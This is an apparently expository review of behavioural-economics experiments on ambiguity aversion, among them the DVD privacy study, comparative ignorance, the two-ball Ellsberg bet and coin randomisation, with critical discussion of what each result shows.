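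In *Causes of ambiguity aversion* (2008), Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker tested the audience effect again with 41 students in a classroom. Each student chose a colour and then an urn. The known urn offered an even chance of a hypothetical €15, and the unknown urn offered an unknown chance of a hypothetical €16. Before choosing, 19 of the students had to write down their name and email address, because a member of the economics department might ask them to explain their choice. Of these, 15 (79%) took the known urn, compared with 11 of the 22 students who gave no details (50%). The difference is significant on the researchers' one-sided test (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

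Half of the anonymous students still gave up a larger prize for known odds. Trautmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity ruled out embarrassment, since people can feel embarrassed by a loss they only imagine. A student also imagines somebody watching when she pictures herself naming a colour, drawing a ball and winning nothing.

### Prizes that nobody else could judge

Money prizes make it hard to remove the influence of an audience, because everybody knows that people would rather have €15 than nothing. For their main experiment, Trautmann and colleagues therefore used prizes that only the subject could rank, two films on DVD worth €7 each, *About a Boy* and *Catch Me if You Can*. In a survey of 50 other students, 70% strongly preferred one film to the other, but they split closely enough that an onlooker could not guess which film a given student wanted.

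The 140 subjects took part one at a time, and every one of them went home with a DVD.

1. The subject decided which film she wanted. In two of the four versions of the experiment she wrote down its title in front of the experimenter, and in the other two she kept it to herself.
2. She assigned the symbol X to one film and O to the other, whichever way she liked.
3. She drew a card from one of two stacks. Each card listed the numbers one to six with an X or an O beside each number. Every card in the known stack had three of each symbol. A card in the unknown stack could have any number of Xs from zero to six.
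4. She rolled a die, and the symbol beside the number decided which film she got.

If she had kept her preference private, the experimenter could watch her leave with *About a Boy* without knowing whether she had won or lost.

In half of the versions, she could draw from either stack for free. In the others, she received €10 and had to buy a card, which cost €9.70 from the known stack and €9.20 from the unknown one.

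| Share of subjects who chose the known stack | Both stacks free | Known stack 50 cents dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote down the film they wanted | Significantly more than half | Not significantly different from half |
| Kept it to themselves | Significantly less than half | 17% |

When subjects had written down their preferences, they showed the usual aversion, and about half would pay 50 cents for the known stack. That is a fair amount, given that they would have paid only €2.19 on average to swap the film they liked less for the one they liked more. When they kept their preferences private, they showed no aversion on average. Across all four versions, privacy lowered the probability of choosing the known stack by about 31 percentage points, while a 50-cent saving on the unknown stack lowered it by about 20.

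The price difference addresses the worry that most subjects were just breaking ties. A subject who found the two stacks equally good, or who didn't care which film she got, should have taken the cheaper stack whether or not the experimenter knew her favourite film.

The comparison also suggests that regret, effort or suspicion was not enough to make the average subject prefer the known stack, because the preference did not survive in private. Subjects in the private versions still found out whether they had won, so they could still regret their choice. The cards were the same and took the same effort to think about. The experimenter had no stake in which film subjects got, and couldn't have rigged the cards against a symbol that subjects assigned themselves. The preference might still survive in private with a larger prize, since few people would dwell for long on having missed the better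 of two films.

Trautmann and colleagues considered whether writing down a film's title makes subjects want that film more, which would mean that the private subjects cared less about winning. They found no difference between the two groups in how much subjects would pay to swap films.

Privacy may also have changed how subjects saw their position relative to the experimenter. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, points out that the instructions stressed keeping the preference secret, which may have made the experimenter look like an opponent. A subject who thought so would have had more reason to stay with the known stack, so this alone does not explain why she left it. But she also knew something the experimenter did not, which may have made her feel less at a disadvantage.

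After the draw, the experimenter asked the private subjects which film they had wanted. Significantly more than half of those who had used the unknown stack said it was the one they had won (p = 0.04). Among those who had used the known stack, the share was not significantly above half. Trautmann and colleagues read this as face-saving by people who had lost in an embarrassing way. Some people's tendency to like whatever they are given would not explain the difference, because it should have affected users of both stacks.

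In a further experiment, the researchers measured people's fear of negative evaluation with a questionnaire scored from 12 to 60. They then offered 63 people a bet on a known or an unknown urn for €15, and told them that the experimenter would read out their decisions and play the bets in front of a group. Of the 63, 46 (73%) chose the known urn. People with above-average fear would have paid €2.91 more for the known urn than for the unknown one, compared with €1.28 among the rest. The two groups' actual choices differed by only 10 percentage points, which was not significant. Everyone in this experiment faced an audience, so the €1.28 could reflect a milder fear of being judged or something unrelated to it.

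The same effect may also occur outside the laboratory. Trautmann and colleagues cite a 2005 study of investors who used both a traditional and an online broker and held more speculative shares in their online accounts. One of them remarked, "I don't have to explain why I want to buy the stock." This comparison is much less controlled than the one with the films, because speculative shares are riskier as well as more ambiguous, and people may open an online account to gamble.

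### Letting the chooser pick the colour

Experimenters usually address the suspicion that an urn is rigged by letting the subject choose the winning colour, as Kocher and colleagues did. This protects her only if the experimenter fills the urn first or does not know which colour she chose. Even then, he could lower her chance of winning by predicting her choice. If he puts in 30 red balls and 70 black ones, and 80% of subjects pick red, their average chance of winning falls to 38%. A subject who worries about being predictable can choose her colour by tossing a coin, as Ellsberg described.

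Most people avoid the unknown urn even when they can choose which colour to bet on. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) offered 200 people online a choice between an urn with 50 red and 50 black chips and an urn with an unknown mix of 101. Participants could bet on either colour, and 71% preferred the known urn. In a second study with 567 German students, some of whom played for a €50 gift card, 68% did.

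These choices offered equal prizes, so some of the majority may have been indifferent. The control group in *Randomize at your own Risk*, an economics experiment, faced a stricter test. Subjects chose a colour and then a bag, and bets on the unknown bag paid slightly more. The DVD experiment was equally strict. About half of the subjects who had announced their favourite film paid the extra 50 cents. They had assigned the symbols themselves and the experimenter gained nothing if they lost, so they were not paying for protection against cheating.

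Another way to deal with suspicion is to have nobody decide what goes into the urn. Chen describes an experiment by Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets (2015), who had volunteers hammer nails into a sloping box without knowing what it was for. Balls rolled down the box, bounced off the nails, and fell into bags at the bottom. The number of balls in each bag determined the contents of the urn. Most subjects still preferred known odds, at about the same rate as with an urn that someone had filled on purpose. This suggests that suspicion adds little to the aversion, at least in a laboratory.

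Letting a subject choose the winning colour removes her reason for caution, but not the habit of caution that Al-Najjar and Weinstein blame for the choices Ellsberg described. If she still avoids the ambiguous bet, the experimenter can conclude that she is not responding to a real danger of being cheated, but habitual suspicion may still influence her choice.

### Being the less informed party

Even an honest experimenter can put people off, because he usually knows what is in the urn. Similarly, a used-car buyer has reason to worry that the seller knows more, even if the seller has not damaged the car, because owners are keener to sell bad cars than good ones. Chen argues that people learn to avoid deals in which the other side knows more, and that they apply this rule to Ellsberg's urn, where it does not help them.

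Chen closed the gap in information by letting the participants determine the unknown outcome themselves. Each picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to send to all the others. A participant's winning symbol was the one that most of the others had sent, so nobody, including the experimenter, could know it in advance. Participants then chose among four bets on a prize of €4, two on a fair coin (heads or tails) and two on the symbols.

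In 14 of 16 sessions in Zurich, with 418 participants, bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the coin. If everyone had been indifferent and picked at random, the two kinds of bet would have been about equally popular. This version didn't reward participants for choosing the bet they preferred. A second version, with five sessions, did reward that choice. It was also closer to Ellsberg's problem, because the computer drew one symbol from a virtual urn holding the symbols sent by all the other participants. Bets on the symbols were again more popular.

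When Chen handed the urn over to the other participants, he also gave people something they thought they could predict, so the result may not mean that people avoid unknown urns because somebody else knows more about them. Participants mostly bet on the symbol they had sent. In the first version, those who had sent a given symbol were 48 percentage points more likely to bet on it than those who had sent the other. Someone who picks the heart because it seems the natural choice may well expect others to pick it too.

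Even a slight expectation of this kind makes the bet attractive under majority rule. If there are 27 other participants and you think each has a 55% chance of having sent the same symbol as you, your symbol has about a 70% chance of having the majority. An ambiguity-averse person could easily prefer that bet to a coin toss. In the virtual urn, a 55% share gives only a 55% chance, but there too, people who believed that a larger share of the others had sent the symbol were more likely to bet on it. They stated these beliefs after betting, so some may have adjusted them to fit their bets.

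Chen accepts that participants' confidence in being like other people could have outweighed a small aversion to ambiguity. A second group that bet on symbols the experimenter had chosen would have helped to separate these two motives, but in the main text he compares his results only with those of earlier studies.

Chen reports that Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) also had fellow subjects fill the urn and found no aversion, whereas the aversion persisted in the experiment where balls and nails filled it. No opponent had private knowledge of the mix in either experiment, but people have some idea of how other people choose and none of how a ball will bounce. This favours the explanation that Chen's participants liked the symbols because they felt able to predict them. Chen objects to the experiment with the nails for a different reason. The instructions said the box was meant to make the contents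 of the bag unpredictable, and subjects may have taken this as a hint to avoid the bag.

### Comparison with what one might have known

Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, proposed a broader explanation that does not require an opponent. People feel ignorant about an unknown urn when they compare it with something they know more about, or compare themselves with someone who knows more. In their studies, people who evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together showed the usual aversion. When separate groups each evaluated only one of the bets, the aversion seemed to disappear.

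People who see only one bet may value known odds and still not offer more for them, because people can miss something they value when they have nothing to compare it with. A tenant who views only a quiet flat may not notice how quiet it is, and may offer the same rent as another tenant who views only a noisy one. If they saw both flats, each would pay more for the quiet one, and wouldn't be making a mistake. Small differences between groups are also hard to detect, because people vary so much in what they will pay for any bet.

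Fox and colleagues describe other studies that changed what people knew, or what others knew, instead of removing the comparison. In a 1991 study by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky, students who knew a lot about football and little about politics preferred betting on a football game to betting on chance when they judged the two equally likely to pay. But they preferred betting on chance to betting on the 1988 presidential election. Students who knew about politics and not football had the opposite preferences. A desire for exact odds would not produce this pattern, since nobody knows the exact odds of a football game. The students seem to have wanted to bet on what they understood.

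Chow and Sarin (2002) asked people to bet on which of two apples had more seeds. People would pay more for the bet while both apples were whole than after somebody had cut them open and counted the seeds. The bettors knew equally little in both cases, but in the second, somebody else knew the answer.

Fox and colleagues combined these findings and proposed that people dislike betting on their own ignorance of something that can be known. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. A single draw from an unknown urn involves both, because the mix is a fact one could find out but the draw is random. They therefore added a bet that involves only epistemic uncertainty, in which the subject names a colour, empties the urn, and wins if most of the chips are that colour.

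If a person has no reason to favour either colour, each of the three bets gives her, on average, about a one-half chance of winning. But people who dislike betting on their ignorance should like the majority bet least, because they can't win it by luck after misjudging the mix.

| Preference | 200 people online | 567 German students |
|---|---|---|
| Known urn over a draw from the unknown urn | 71% | 68% |
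| Known urn over the majority bet | 70% | 68% |
| Known urn over both | 56% | 56% |
| A draw over the majority bet, among those who preferred the known urn to both | 65% of 113 | 56% of 315 |

The last row fits the hypothesis, though only narrowly in the second study. It also fits some of the formal theories. In the smooth model, averaging over the possible mixes lowers a bet's value more when its chance of winning varies more between mixes. The chance of winning a single draw varies with the mix, but the chance of winning the majority bet is either zero or one, so the model values the majority bet less. Someone who values chances as such would rank the bets the same way. So would a worst-case chooser who thinks the urn holds at least 41 chips of each colour, since she is sure of roughly a 40% chance on a draw and of nothing on the majority bet. The ranking therefore does not show that people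 are trying to avoid looking or feeling ignorant.

A third study, with 721 people waiting at a government office in Münster, varied knowledge more directly. Before a football match between Cologne and Augsburg, each person chose between two bets for a €100 gift card, one that bookmakers currently favoured Cologne and the other that Cologne would win. Each then chose between the opposite bets, that bookmakers did not favour Cologne and that Cologne would not win. Someone who thinks Cologne is more likely to win than to be the favourite should bet on the match first and on the bookmakers second. Betting on the match both times produces the same contradiction as Ellsberg's urns.

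Among the 332 people who rated their knowledge of the match at the lowest of seven levels, 45% bet on the match both times and 19% bet on the bookmakers both times. Among the 20 who gave the highest rating, the figures were 25% and 10%. So people who knew little preferred to bet on an outcome that chance might settle in their favour rather than on a fact they could have looked up. In two later studies, Fox and colleagues found that describing an uncertain outcome as more knowable or more random changed how attractive people found it. This result is hard to explain with formal theories in which only payoffs and probabilities count.

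Ignorance and an audience may both put people off a bet by making a loss more embarrassing. Heath and Tversky suggested that a bet brings satisfaction or embarrassment as well as money, and it is more embarrassing to lose through ignorance than through bad luck. The ignorance is harder to excuse if someone else knows the answer. On this view, people want known odds so that they can lose without blame, and losing without known odds is worse when there is an informed rival or an onlooker. The DVD experiment supports this. When subjects kept their preference private, nobody could tell whether they had lost, and the average aversion disappeared even though the unknown cards remained just as unknown.

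### Saving effort

Known odds also spare people the work of thinking about what the mix might be. In *Toward a Structurally-Sound Model of Uncertainty-Related Personality Traits*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Minnesota, Rautu (2018) tried to separate the wish to avoid this work from the fear of a bad result. He gave 246 students two tasks that differed in what made ambiguity unpleasant.

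In the brightness task, which was meant to be threatening, students judged whether a grey circle counted as light or dark. Circles in the middle of the range were hard to classify, and for one shade the right answer varied at random. After a third of their errors, the students heard a loud, unpleasant noise through headphones. The majority task was meant to be tiring. Students judged whether squares, pentagons or heptagons were the most common among 20 scattered shapes, and they heard no noise after errors.

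Rautu measured avoidance in two ways. In one part of each task, the students could skip an item by pressing a key. In another part, they repeatedly chose between two patterns on a screen, one of which led to a run with many more ambiguous items. He told them the patterns differed, but not how. They chose the pattern that led to fewer ambiguous items 71% of the time in the majority task and 64% of the time in the brightness task.

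People avoid ambiguous items even when errors carry no penalty. In the majority task, students who said they preferred the easier pattern because it took less effort chose it more often, while worry about errors made no difference. In the brightness task, both effort and worry made a difference.

The tasks did not fully separate the two motives, however. On a five-point scale, students rated the brightness task far more worrying than the majority task (3.3 against 1.9), but they rated the majority task only slightly more demanding than the brightness task (2.7 against 2.3). Rautu suggests that the threat of the noise made students try harder, which would make a threatening task tiring too. Students who avoided ambiguity in one task also tended to avoid it in the other. Those who said on a questionnaire that they disliked mental effort were no more likely to avoid the ambiguous items, even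 in the task meant to tire them.

A greater problem here is that the ambiguity came from items that were hard to tell apart, not from unknown odds. A student who skips a middling grey circle avoids a likely error, whereas a person who takes the known urn does not improve her average chance of winning. She might still take it because it is less work to think about, but the thesis does not test that. The DVD experiment is again the better evidence. The unknown cards took just as much thought in private as in public, but any effort saved by choosing the known stack did not make the average subject prefer it when her favourite film was a secret.

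### Individuals behind the average

Removing a motive can eliminate the average preference while leaving some people's preferences intact. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 30 prefer an urn with known odds, 30 prefer one with unknown odds and 40 are indifferent. If the indifferent people split evenly, 50 people choose each urn. The group shows no aversion on average, even though 30 of its members would pay to avoid the unknown urn.

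Real groups contain people of both kinds. Among the 567 students studied by Fox and colleagues, 56% preferred the known urn to both other bets, but 19% preferred both other bets to the known urn. An experiment that shifts the first group towards indifference could leave the two groups in balance while many people in the first group still prefer the known urn.

In the DVD experiment, 17% of subjects paid an extra 50 cents for the known stack even when their preferences were private. They could not have been breaking a tie, since they paid more for their choice, and most of the usual suspected motives gave them little reason to do so. Some of them may have wanted known odds for their own sake.

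Another possibility is that the private versions did not feel private. Afterwards, the experimenter asked subjects in these versions whether he could have guessed which film they wanted, and those who had chosen the known stack were significantly more likely to think so. Some of the 17% may therefore have been trying to avoid a judgement they thought he could still make. The rest may have been following a cautious rule that people apply even when unobserved, or may have misunderstood the cards.

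We also cannot tell whether these people had the strongest aversion to begin with, because each subject took part in only one version. To find out, the experimenter would have to observe the same person at several prices, both when her preference was announced and when it was hidden. If she paid 50 cents in public and nothing in private, she would have wanted protection from blame. If she paid the same amount both times, her willingness to pay would still need another explanation.

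## Bets in which avoiding ambiguity cannot help

An experimenter who removes motives one at a time can't be sure of having removed them all. Another kind of test offers a bet on an unknown urn that is at least as good as the bet on the known urn, whatever the unknown urn holds. Choosing the known urn then can't raise the chance of winning or protect against a bad mix or a cheat. Someone who still chooses it either wants something other than the best chance of the prize or doesn't understand the bet.

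### The two-ball bet

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) used a bet of this kind in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*. The player draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back, and draws again. She wins if the two balls have the same colour.

Let *p* be the share of red balls. The chance of two reds is *p*² and the chance of two blues is (1 − *p*)², so her chance of winning is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)².

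A square is never negative, so the chance is never below one half. It is one half when the urn is evenly split, and it rises as the mix becomes more uneven, to 0.52 with 60 balls of one colour, 0.625 with 75 and 1 with 100. A known urn with 50 balls of each colour is therefore the worst urn she could draw from. The unknown urn is equally good if it is evenly split, and better otherwise.

A maxmin chooser who thinks an even split is possible values both urns at 0.50 and has no reason to prefer the known one. Anyone who averages over the possible mixes, whether by the smooth model or because she values chances, should prefer the unknown urn. Suspicion is no reason to avoid that urn, because the player doesn't pick a colour and the worst a cheat could do is split the urn evenly. Of the ends discussed earlier, only escaping judgement, escaping regret and saving effort could still explain a preference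 for the known urn.

Only a strong dislike of unknown odds for their own sake could also explain choosing the known urn. Suppose the player thinks every mix from 0 to 100 red balls is equally likely. The average of (*p* − ½)² over those mixes is 0.085, so her average chance of winning is ½ + 2 × 0.085, or 0.67. If she subtracts 0.10 for not knowing the odds, she still values the unknown urn at 0.57 and chooses it.

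### What people would pay

Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 people online, matched to the US population by age and gender, and kept the 708 who passed checks on attention and consistency. Every bet paid $3 or nothing. Subjects chose between each bet and each of a list of sure amounts from $0 to $3, which gave their certainty equivalent to within 10 cents. Subjects priced the main bets twice. The table averages the two rounds, which an earlier version of *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus 2022) lists separately.

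| Bet | Chance of winning | Mean price |
|---|---|---|
| One ball, known urn | 50% | 118.1 cents |
| One ball, unknown urn | unknown | 105.8 cents |
| Two balls, known urn | 50% | 109.6 cents |
| Two balls, unknown urn | 50% or more | 101.0 cents |

In the main result, 54.9% of subjects priced the one-ball bet on the known urn above the two-ball bet on the unknown urn, and the mean prices differed by 17 cents. But those bets differ in the number of draws as well as in whether the odds are known. When both bets involve two draws, 44.6% of subjects priced the known urn higher, and the mean prices differed by 8.6 cents. The other 8.5 cents is the difference in mean price between drawing one ball and drawing two from the known urn, where the chance of winning is one half either way. So about half of the 17-cent gap is not due to ambiguity. Jabarian and Lazarus report both comparisons but prefer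 the one-ball baseline because other experiments use it.

The 8.6 cents is too large to be chance (*t* = 7.4). The 44.6% is harder to interpret, because a subject who values two bets equally but prices each a little carelessly will usually seem to prefer one.

### Whether people understood the bet

Jabarian and Lazarus concluded that people avoid ambiguity "per se", not because it might lead to a worse result. That conclusion depends on subjects having understood that the unknown urn could only help them.

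To check this, the researchers had 179 of the subjects price three more two-ball bets, in which they knew something about the mix.

| Number of red balls | Chance of winning | Mean price |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 50% to 52% | 98.6 cents |
| 60 to 100 | 52% or more | 132.2 cents |
| 95 to 100 | 90.5% or more | 207.7 cents |
| Unknown | 50% or more | 97.2 cents |

Of the 179 subjects, 147 ranked the three new bets correctly, allowing for ties. Jabarian and Lazarus infer that subjects knew uneven urns were better. But a subject could get the ranking right just by noticing that an urn with mostly red balls will usually produce two reds. She could do this without noticing that an even split is the worst case, which is what makes the unknown urn safe.

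The last row of the table suggests that many subjects had not noticed this. The subjects paid about the same for the urn with 40 to 60 red balls as for the wholly unknown urn. The odds are unknown for both, but if all mixes are equally likely, the average chance of winning is about 51% for the first urn and 67% for the second. Someone who understood this should have paid more for the wholly unknown urn, unless she disliked a wide range of possible odds much more than a narrow one.

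Jabarian and Lazarus also reasoned that if a misunderstanding led people to undervalue the two-ball bet, pricing the three new bets might correct it. They found no detectable effect, as the 17-cent gap was 1.1 cents larger among subjects who priced the new bets than among the others (p = 0.63). However, only half of that group priced the new bets before the main ones, which dilutes any effect of learning. Given the margin of error, pricing the new bets first could have reduced the gap by as much as 11 cents.

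A subject might also have imagined that the contents of the urn change between the two draws, perhaps because somebody adjusts the urn after seeing the first ball. To test for worry about such tampering, the researchers offered bets with one ball from each urn, in either order. If somebody could adjust the unknown urn to spoil a match, drawing from it second would be worse than drawing from it first. The 179 people who priced these bets valued the two orders within about two cents of each other, so there was no sign of this worry.

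Another version is that subjects treated two draws from one unknown urn like single draws from two unknown urns filled separately. One of those urns might be all red and the other all blue, in which case the player can't win. When 192 subjects priced a bet on two such urns, they valued it only 1.7 cents below the bet on one unknown urn, and the difference was not significant. Jabarian and Lazarus accept that they can't rule out this confusion, but argue that it would not be enough to explain the result, since the chance of a match would still be at least one half. That is true on average if the same random procedure fills both urns, but not in the worst case, so a confused subject who followed a worst-case rule would have had good reason to prefer the known urn.

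### A bet with known odds that people also undervalued

The strongest evidence against the "per se" conclusion comes from the same experiment. Another 158 subjects priced a two-ball bet on an urn that a lottery would fill. The researchers told them that all 101 possible mixes were equally likely, so the bet involved no ambiguity. By the calculation above, it wins 67% of the time and pays $2.01 on average, compared with $1.50 for drawing one ball from the known urn.

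Subjects priced it at 103.8 cents on average, about 13 cents less than they would pay for the one-ball bet. A dislike of unknown odds can't explain this. A dislike of risk can't either, because the prizes are the same and the chance of winning is higher. Either the subjects didn't work out the chance of winning, or they disliked the bet because that chance was hard to work out.

The same explanation would account for most of the low price for the unknown urn. That price was 17 cents below the price of the one-ball bet, a shortfall not significantly different from the other bet's (*t* = 1.05). People who undervalued one of the two bets also tended to undervalue the other, with a correlation of 0.92 after a correction for careless pricing. But some of that correlation arises because the researchers measured both shortfalls from the same one-ball price.

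Prices for a three-ball bet also suggest that people were not calculating. The bet has a 25% chance of winning, which requires drawing three balls of the same colour from the known urn, and it pays 75 cents on average. Subjects priced it at 97.7 cents, only 12 cents less than the two-ball bet, which wins twice as often.

Subjects' aversion to ambiguity in the one-ball bet is too small to explain the two-ball prices on its own. They paid 118.1 cents for a known 50% chance, or about 2.4 cents per percentage point, and 12.3 cents less for the one-ball bet on the unknown urn. If prices rise roughly in proportion to the chance of winning, not knowing the odds lowered the price as much as a drop of about five points in that chance. Someone who expected the two-ball bet on the unknown urn to win 67% of the time and subtracted five points should have paid about 146 cents, but the mean price was 101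 cents. An expectation that the unknown urn was close to an even split could explain this low price, but not the almost equally low price of the lottery-filled urn, where subjects knew that every mix was equally likely.

Complexity has not been shown to explain everything. An urn filled by a lottery over 101 mixes takes longer to describe than an unknown urn, so people might value the first less because it is complex and the second less because it is ambiguous. Jabarian and Lazarus acknowledge that complexity and ambiguity are difficult to separate, and propose simpler bets that could separate them.

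In one such bet, the player wins if she draws a single red ball, and the unknown urn holds at least 50 red balls in 100. Anyone can see that the unknown urn is no worse than the known one, and Jabarian and Lazarus expect people to choose it. If they are right, people will accept ambiguity that they can easily see is harmless, and any dislike of unknown odds for their own sake is too weak to outweigh the likely gain. Jabarian and Lazarus also suggest an urn with between 50 and 60 red balls, which would be a more sensitive test because the gain is smaller.

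In another proposal, the two-ball urn has only three possible mixes, 50:50, 75:25 and 25:75, and the subject also prices the bet for each mix separately. Suppose she pays more for either uneven urn than for the even one, but less for an urn that could be any of the three than for the even one. Her dislike of the unknown urn could not then be explained by a misjudgment of which mixes are good for her.

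### Ambiguity in the prize as well as the chance

Two other experiments changed what the urn's mix affects. In the one by Chun-Lei Yang and Lan Yao (2017), as Jabarian and Lazarus describe it, the player draws two balls with replacement, either from an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls or from one whose mix is unknown. She gets 50 yuan if the first ball is red and another 50 if the second is white. If the share of red balls is *p*, her average payoff is 50*p* + 50(1 − *p*), which is 50 yuan whatever the mix.

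The mix does affect the risk. Two balls of the same colour pay exactly 50 yuan, while two of different colours pay either 0 or 100. The more uneven the mix, the more likely the colours are to match, so the payoff varies most for the evenly split urn. Anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the unknown urn, which has the same average payoff and cannot be riskier.

In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) report that between 27% and 52% of Yang and Yao's subjects, depending on the version, made choices that neither expected utility nor the usual theories of ambiguity aversion allow. But people who saw no difference between the urns and picked at random would also choose the known one about half the time. The figures therefore show that many people did not act on the unknown urn's advantage, but not that they wanted known odds.

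Eliaz and Ortoleva (2011), in *A Variation on Ellsberg*, used a bag of 60 chips, of which 20 were black and the rest red or green in unknown proportion. They let the mix of red and green determine the chance of winning, the size of the prize, or both. They asked 108 students at the California Institute of Technology to compare these bets two at a time, and analysed the 80 whose choices formed a consistent ranking. Each bet on red in the table also had a version with red and green swapped. The average payoffs assume that every mix is equally likely.

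| Bet | Wins on | Prize | Average payoff | Preferred the known bet to this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | black | $20 | $6.67 | – |
| Unknown chance | red | $20 | $6.67 | 84% |
| Unknown prize | black | $1 for each red chip | $6.67 | 85% |
| Chance and prize rise together | red | $1 for each red chip | $9.00 | 50% |
| Prize falls as chance rises | red | $1 for each green chip | $4.33 | 90% |

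Half of the students passed over the known bet in favor of the one in which the unknown chance and the unknown prize rise together. Among those who showed the usual aversion, 40% ranked it above every other bet they compared it with. If people simply disliked missing information, the bets with both an unknown chance and an unknown prize should have been the least popular.

A natural explanation is that it pays more on average. With *r* red chips, the average payoff is *r*/60 × *r*, or *r*²/60 dollars, and squaring gives extra weight to the mixes with many red chips. Unlike the two-ball bet, this one can be worse than the known bet, since it pays nothing if there are no red chips. The students who took it gave up both known odds and a guaranteed chance of winning for about $2.33 more on average, or for a chance at a prize of up to $40. Many people will therefore give up known odds for a modest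 sum, so they may want known odds for their own sake, but not at any cost.

The result also constrains the worst-case rule. A maxmin chooser who takes seriously the possibility that the bag holds exactly 15 red chips values the rising bet at no more than 15²/60, or $3.75, and rejects it. A maxmin chooser who cares only about average payoffs accepts the bet only if the average of *r*² is at least 400 under every distribution she considers. That average equals the variance of *r* plus the square of its mean, so a distribution with a mean of 18 red chips must have a standard deviation of at least 8.7. Eliaz and Ortoleva call this attitude "skeptical pessimism", because even at her most pessimistic she must allow that she might be wrong and that the bag might hold many red chips.

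### Tossing a coin to pick the colour

The rule for winning the two-ball bet guarantees the player a chance of at least one half. In Ellsberg's ordinary bet, the coin toss that Raiffa proposed in 1961 gives her an even chance whatever the mix of balls in the unknown urn. If the known urn holds only 49 winning balls, betting on it is therefore dominated.

This argument faces an objection if the coin is tossed before the draw. Once the coin has picked a colour, the maxmin chooser who considers mixes from 40 to 60 red balls values her bet at only 0.40. If she looks ahead to that moment, tossing the coin seems to gain her nothing. The objection fails if she tosses the coin after the draw, because the coin then has an even chance of matching whichever colour was drawn. Some theories, including those of Seo (2009) and Saito (2015), therefore allow the order to matter.

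Avoiding ambiguity also cannot help in the mixed two-ball bets that Jabarian and Lazarus used to test for a changing urn. If the player draws from the known urn first, that ball works like a coin flip that picks the colour she needs from the unknown urn. If she draws from the known urn second, the coin flip comes after the unknown draw. Her chance of winning is exactly one half in either order. Subjects priced the two orders about equally, but both about 11 cents below two draws from the known urn. They either didn't see that the known urn cancelled out the ambiguity, or disliked having an unknown urn involved at all.

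*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) lists four reasons why someone who would benefit from the coin might not use it. She may not think of it, may not understand why it helps, may have no coin, or may be unable to stick to the result, like the maxmin chooser who wants to change her bet once the coin has landed.

In their experiment, students in California made one choice for a $10 prize. They could bet on white from a box with 49 white balls and 51 red ones, or on green or yellow from a box with an unknown mix of the two. Some could also choose a coin bet, in which another student tossed a coin after the draws to decide between green and yellow. This removed both the difficulty of sticking to the result and the objection about order.

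Some students first watched short videos. One went through each colour that might be drawn from the unknown box and showed that the coin bet wins half the time in either case. The other went through each way the coin might land and showed that the chance of winning is then unknown. Students who couldn't choose the coin bet saw versions about an imaginary coin.

| Videos | No coin bet: chose white | Coin bet on offer: chose white | Coin bet on offer: chose the coin |
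|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% of 58 | 37% of 54 | 26% |
| For the coin | 27% of 44 | 29% of 48 | 67% |
| Against the coin | – | 41% of 44 | 41% |
| Both | 58% of 60 | 23% of 56 | 55% |

Without a video, the share who chose white fell from 45% to 37% when the coin was offered, but the drop was not significant. After both videos, the difference was large (58% against 23%, p < 0.001), though the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the data.

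The difference fits an instrumental preference. A student who wants white because it guarantees a chance of winning should give it up when the coin guarantees a slightly better chance. Up to 35% of students (58% minus 23%) seem to have had this kind of preference. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that such people would find it useful to have someone toss a coin and hold them to the result.

The 23% who still chose white made a choice that neither the worst-case rule nor the smooth model allows. They may have valued known odds for their own sake, but choosing white lowered their chance of winning by only one percentage point, a loss of 10 cents on average. A very slight preference, or inattention, would be enough to explain their choice. Offering a known box with 40 winning balls instead of 49 would show how many of them would give up more for known odds.

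Jabarian and Lazarus suggest that the videos may have changed choices by hinting at what the experimenters wanted. Kuzmics and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the two videos a matching structure, recommending no bet in either and having an outsider read the scripts. Some signs of such an effect remain. After the video *against* the coin, 41% chose the coin, compared with 26% of those who saw no video, although that difference could be due to chance. When no coin bet was offered, 27% chose white after the favourable video alone and 58% after both videos, so the students were easily swayed by whichever arguments they had heard. Without the coin bet, 17% said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% when it was offered.

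*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, by Kuzmics and colleagues, recounts earlier experiments that offered the coin without explaining it. Very few people chose the coin, and more chose a dominated option than chose the coin. The order of the coin flip and the draw made no difference to their choices. This counts against the idea that people reject the coin because it comes at the wrong time, and suggests that most don't see how it helps them.

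In the separate experiment in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, 27 subjects said in advance how they would bet on the same two boxes after seeing each possible result of two draws, with replacement, from the unknown box. Green then yellow is as likely as yellow then green, whatever the mix, so the order of two different colours works like a fair coin. When the colours differ, a subject who bets on green after one order and on yellow after the other wins half the time, while a subject who bets on white after both orders wins only 49% of the time.

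Seventeen of the 27 subjects chose white after both orders, and one more chose a different dominated plan. When Kuzmics and colleagues asked the subjects how they would have bet without the extra draws, 15 of the 17 said they would have chosen white, compared with two of the nine whose plans fitted expected utility. The same motive or habit probably led those 15 to white in both problems. But the hidden coin is hard to spot, and a subject who missed it could have chosen white to guarantee a 49% chance of winning. Her choice would then be a poor means to an ordinary end, not evidence that she wanted known odds for their own sake.

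### Hedging through the payment rule

To save money, experimenters often ask subjects several questions and pay for one chosen at random. In doing so, they sometimes unintentionally give the subjects the equivalent of a coin flip.

Suppose a subject chooses between a known urn with 49 winning balls and a bet on red from the unknown urn, and then between the known urn and a bet on black. A coin decides which answer counts. Her chance of winning is 50% if she takes the unknown urn both times, as with Raiffa's coin, and 49% if she takes the known urn both times. A maxmin chooser who treats the two questions as one decision should therefore take the unknown urn twice, even though she would avoid it if she faced either question alone. The experimenter would conclude from these choices that she doesn't mind ambiguity.

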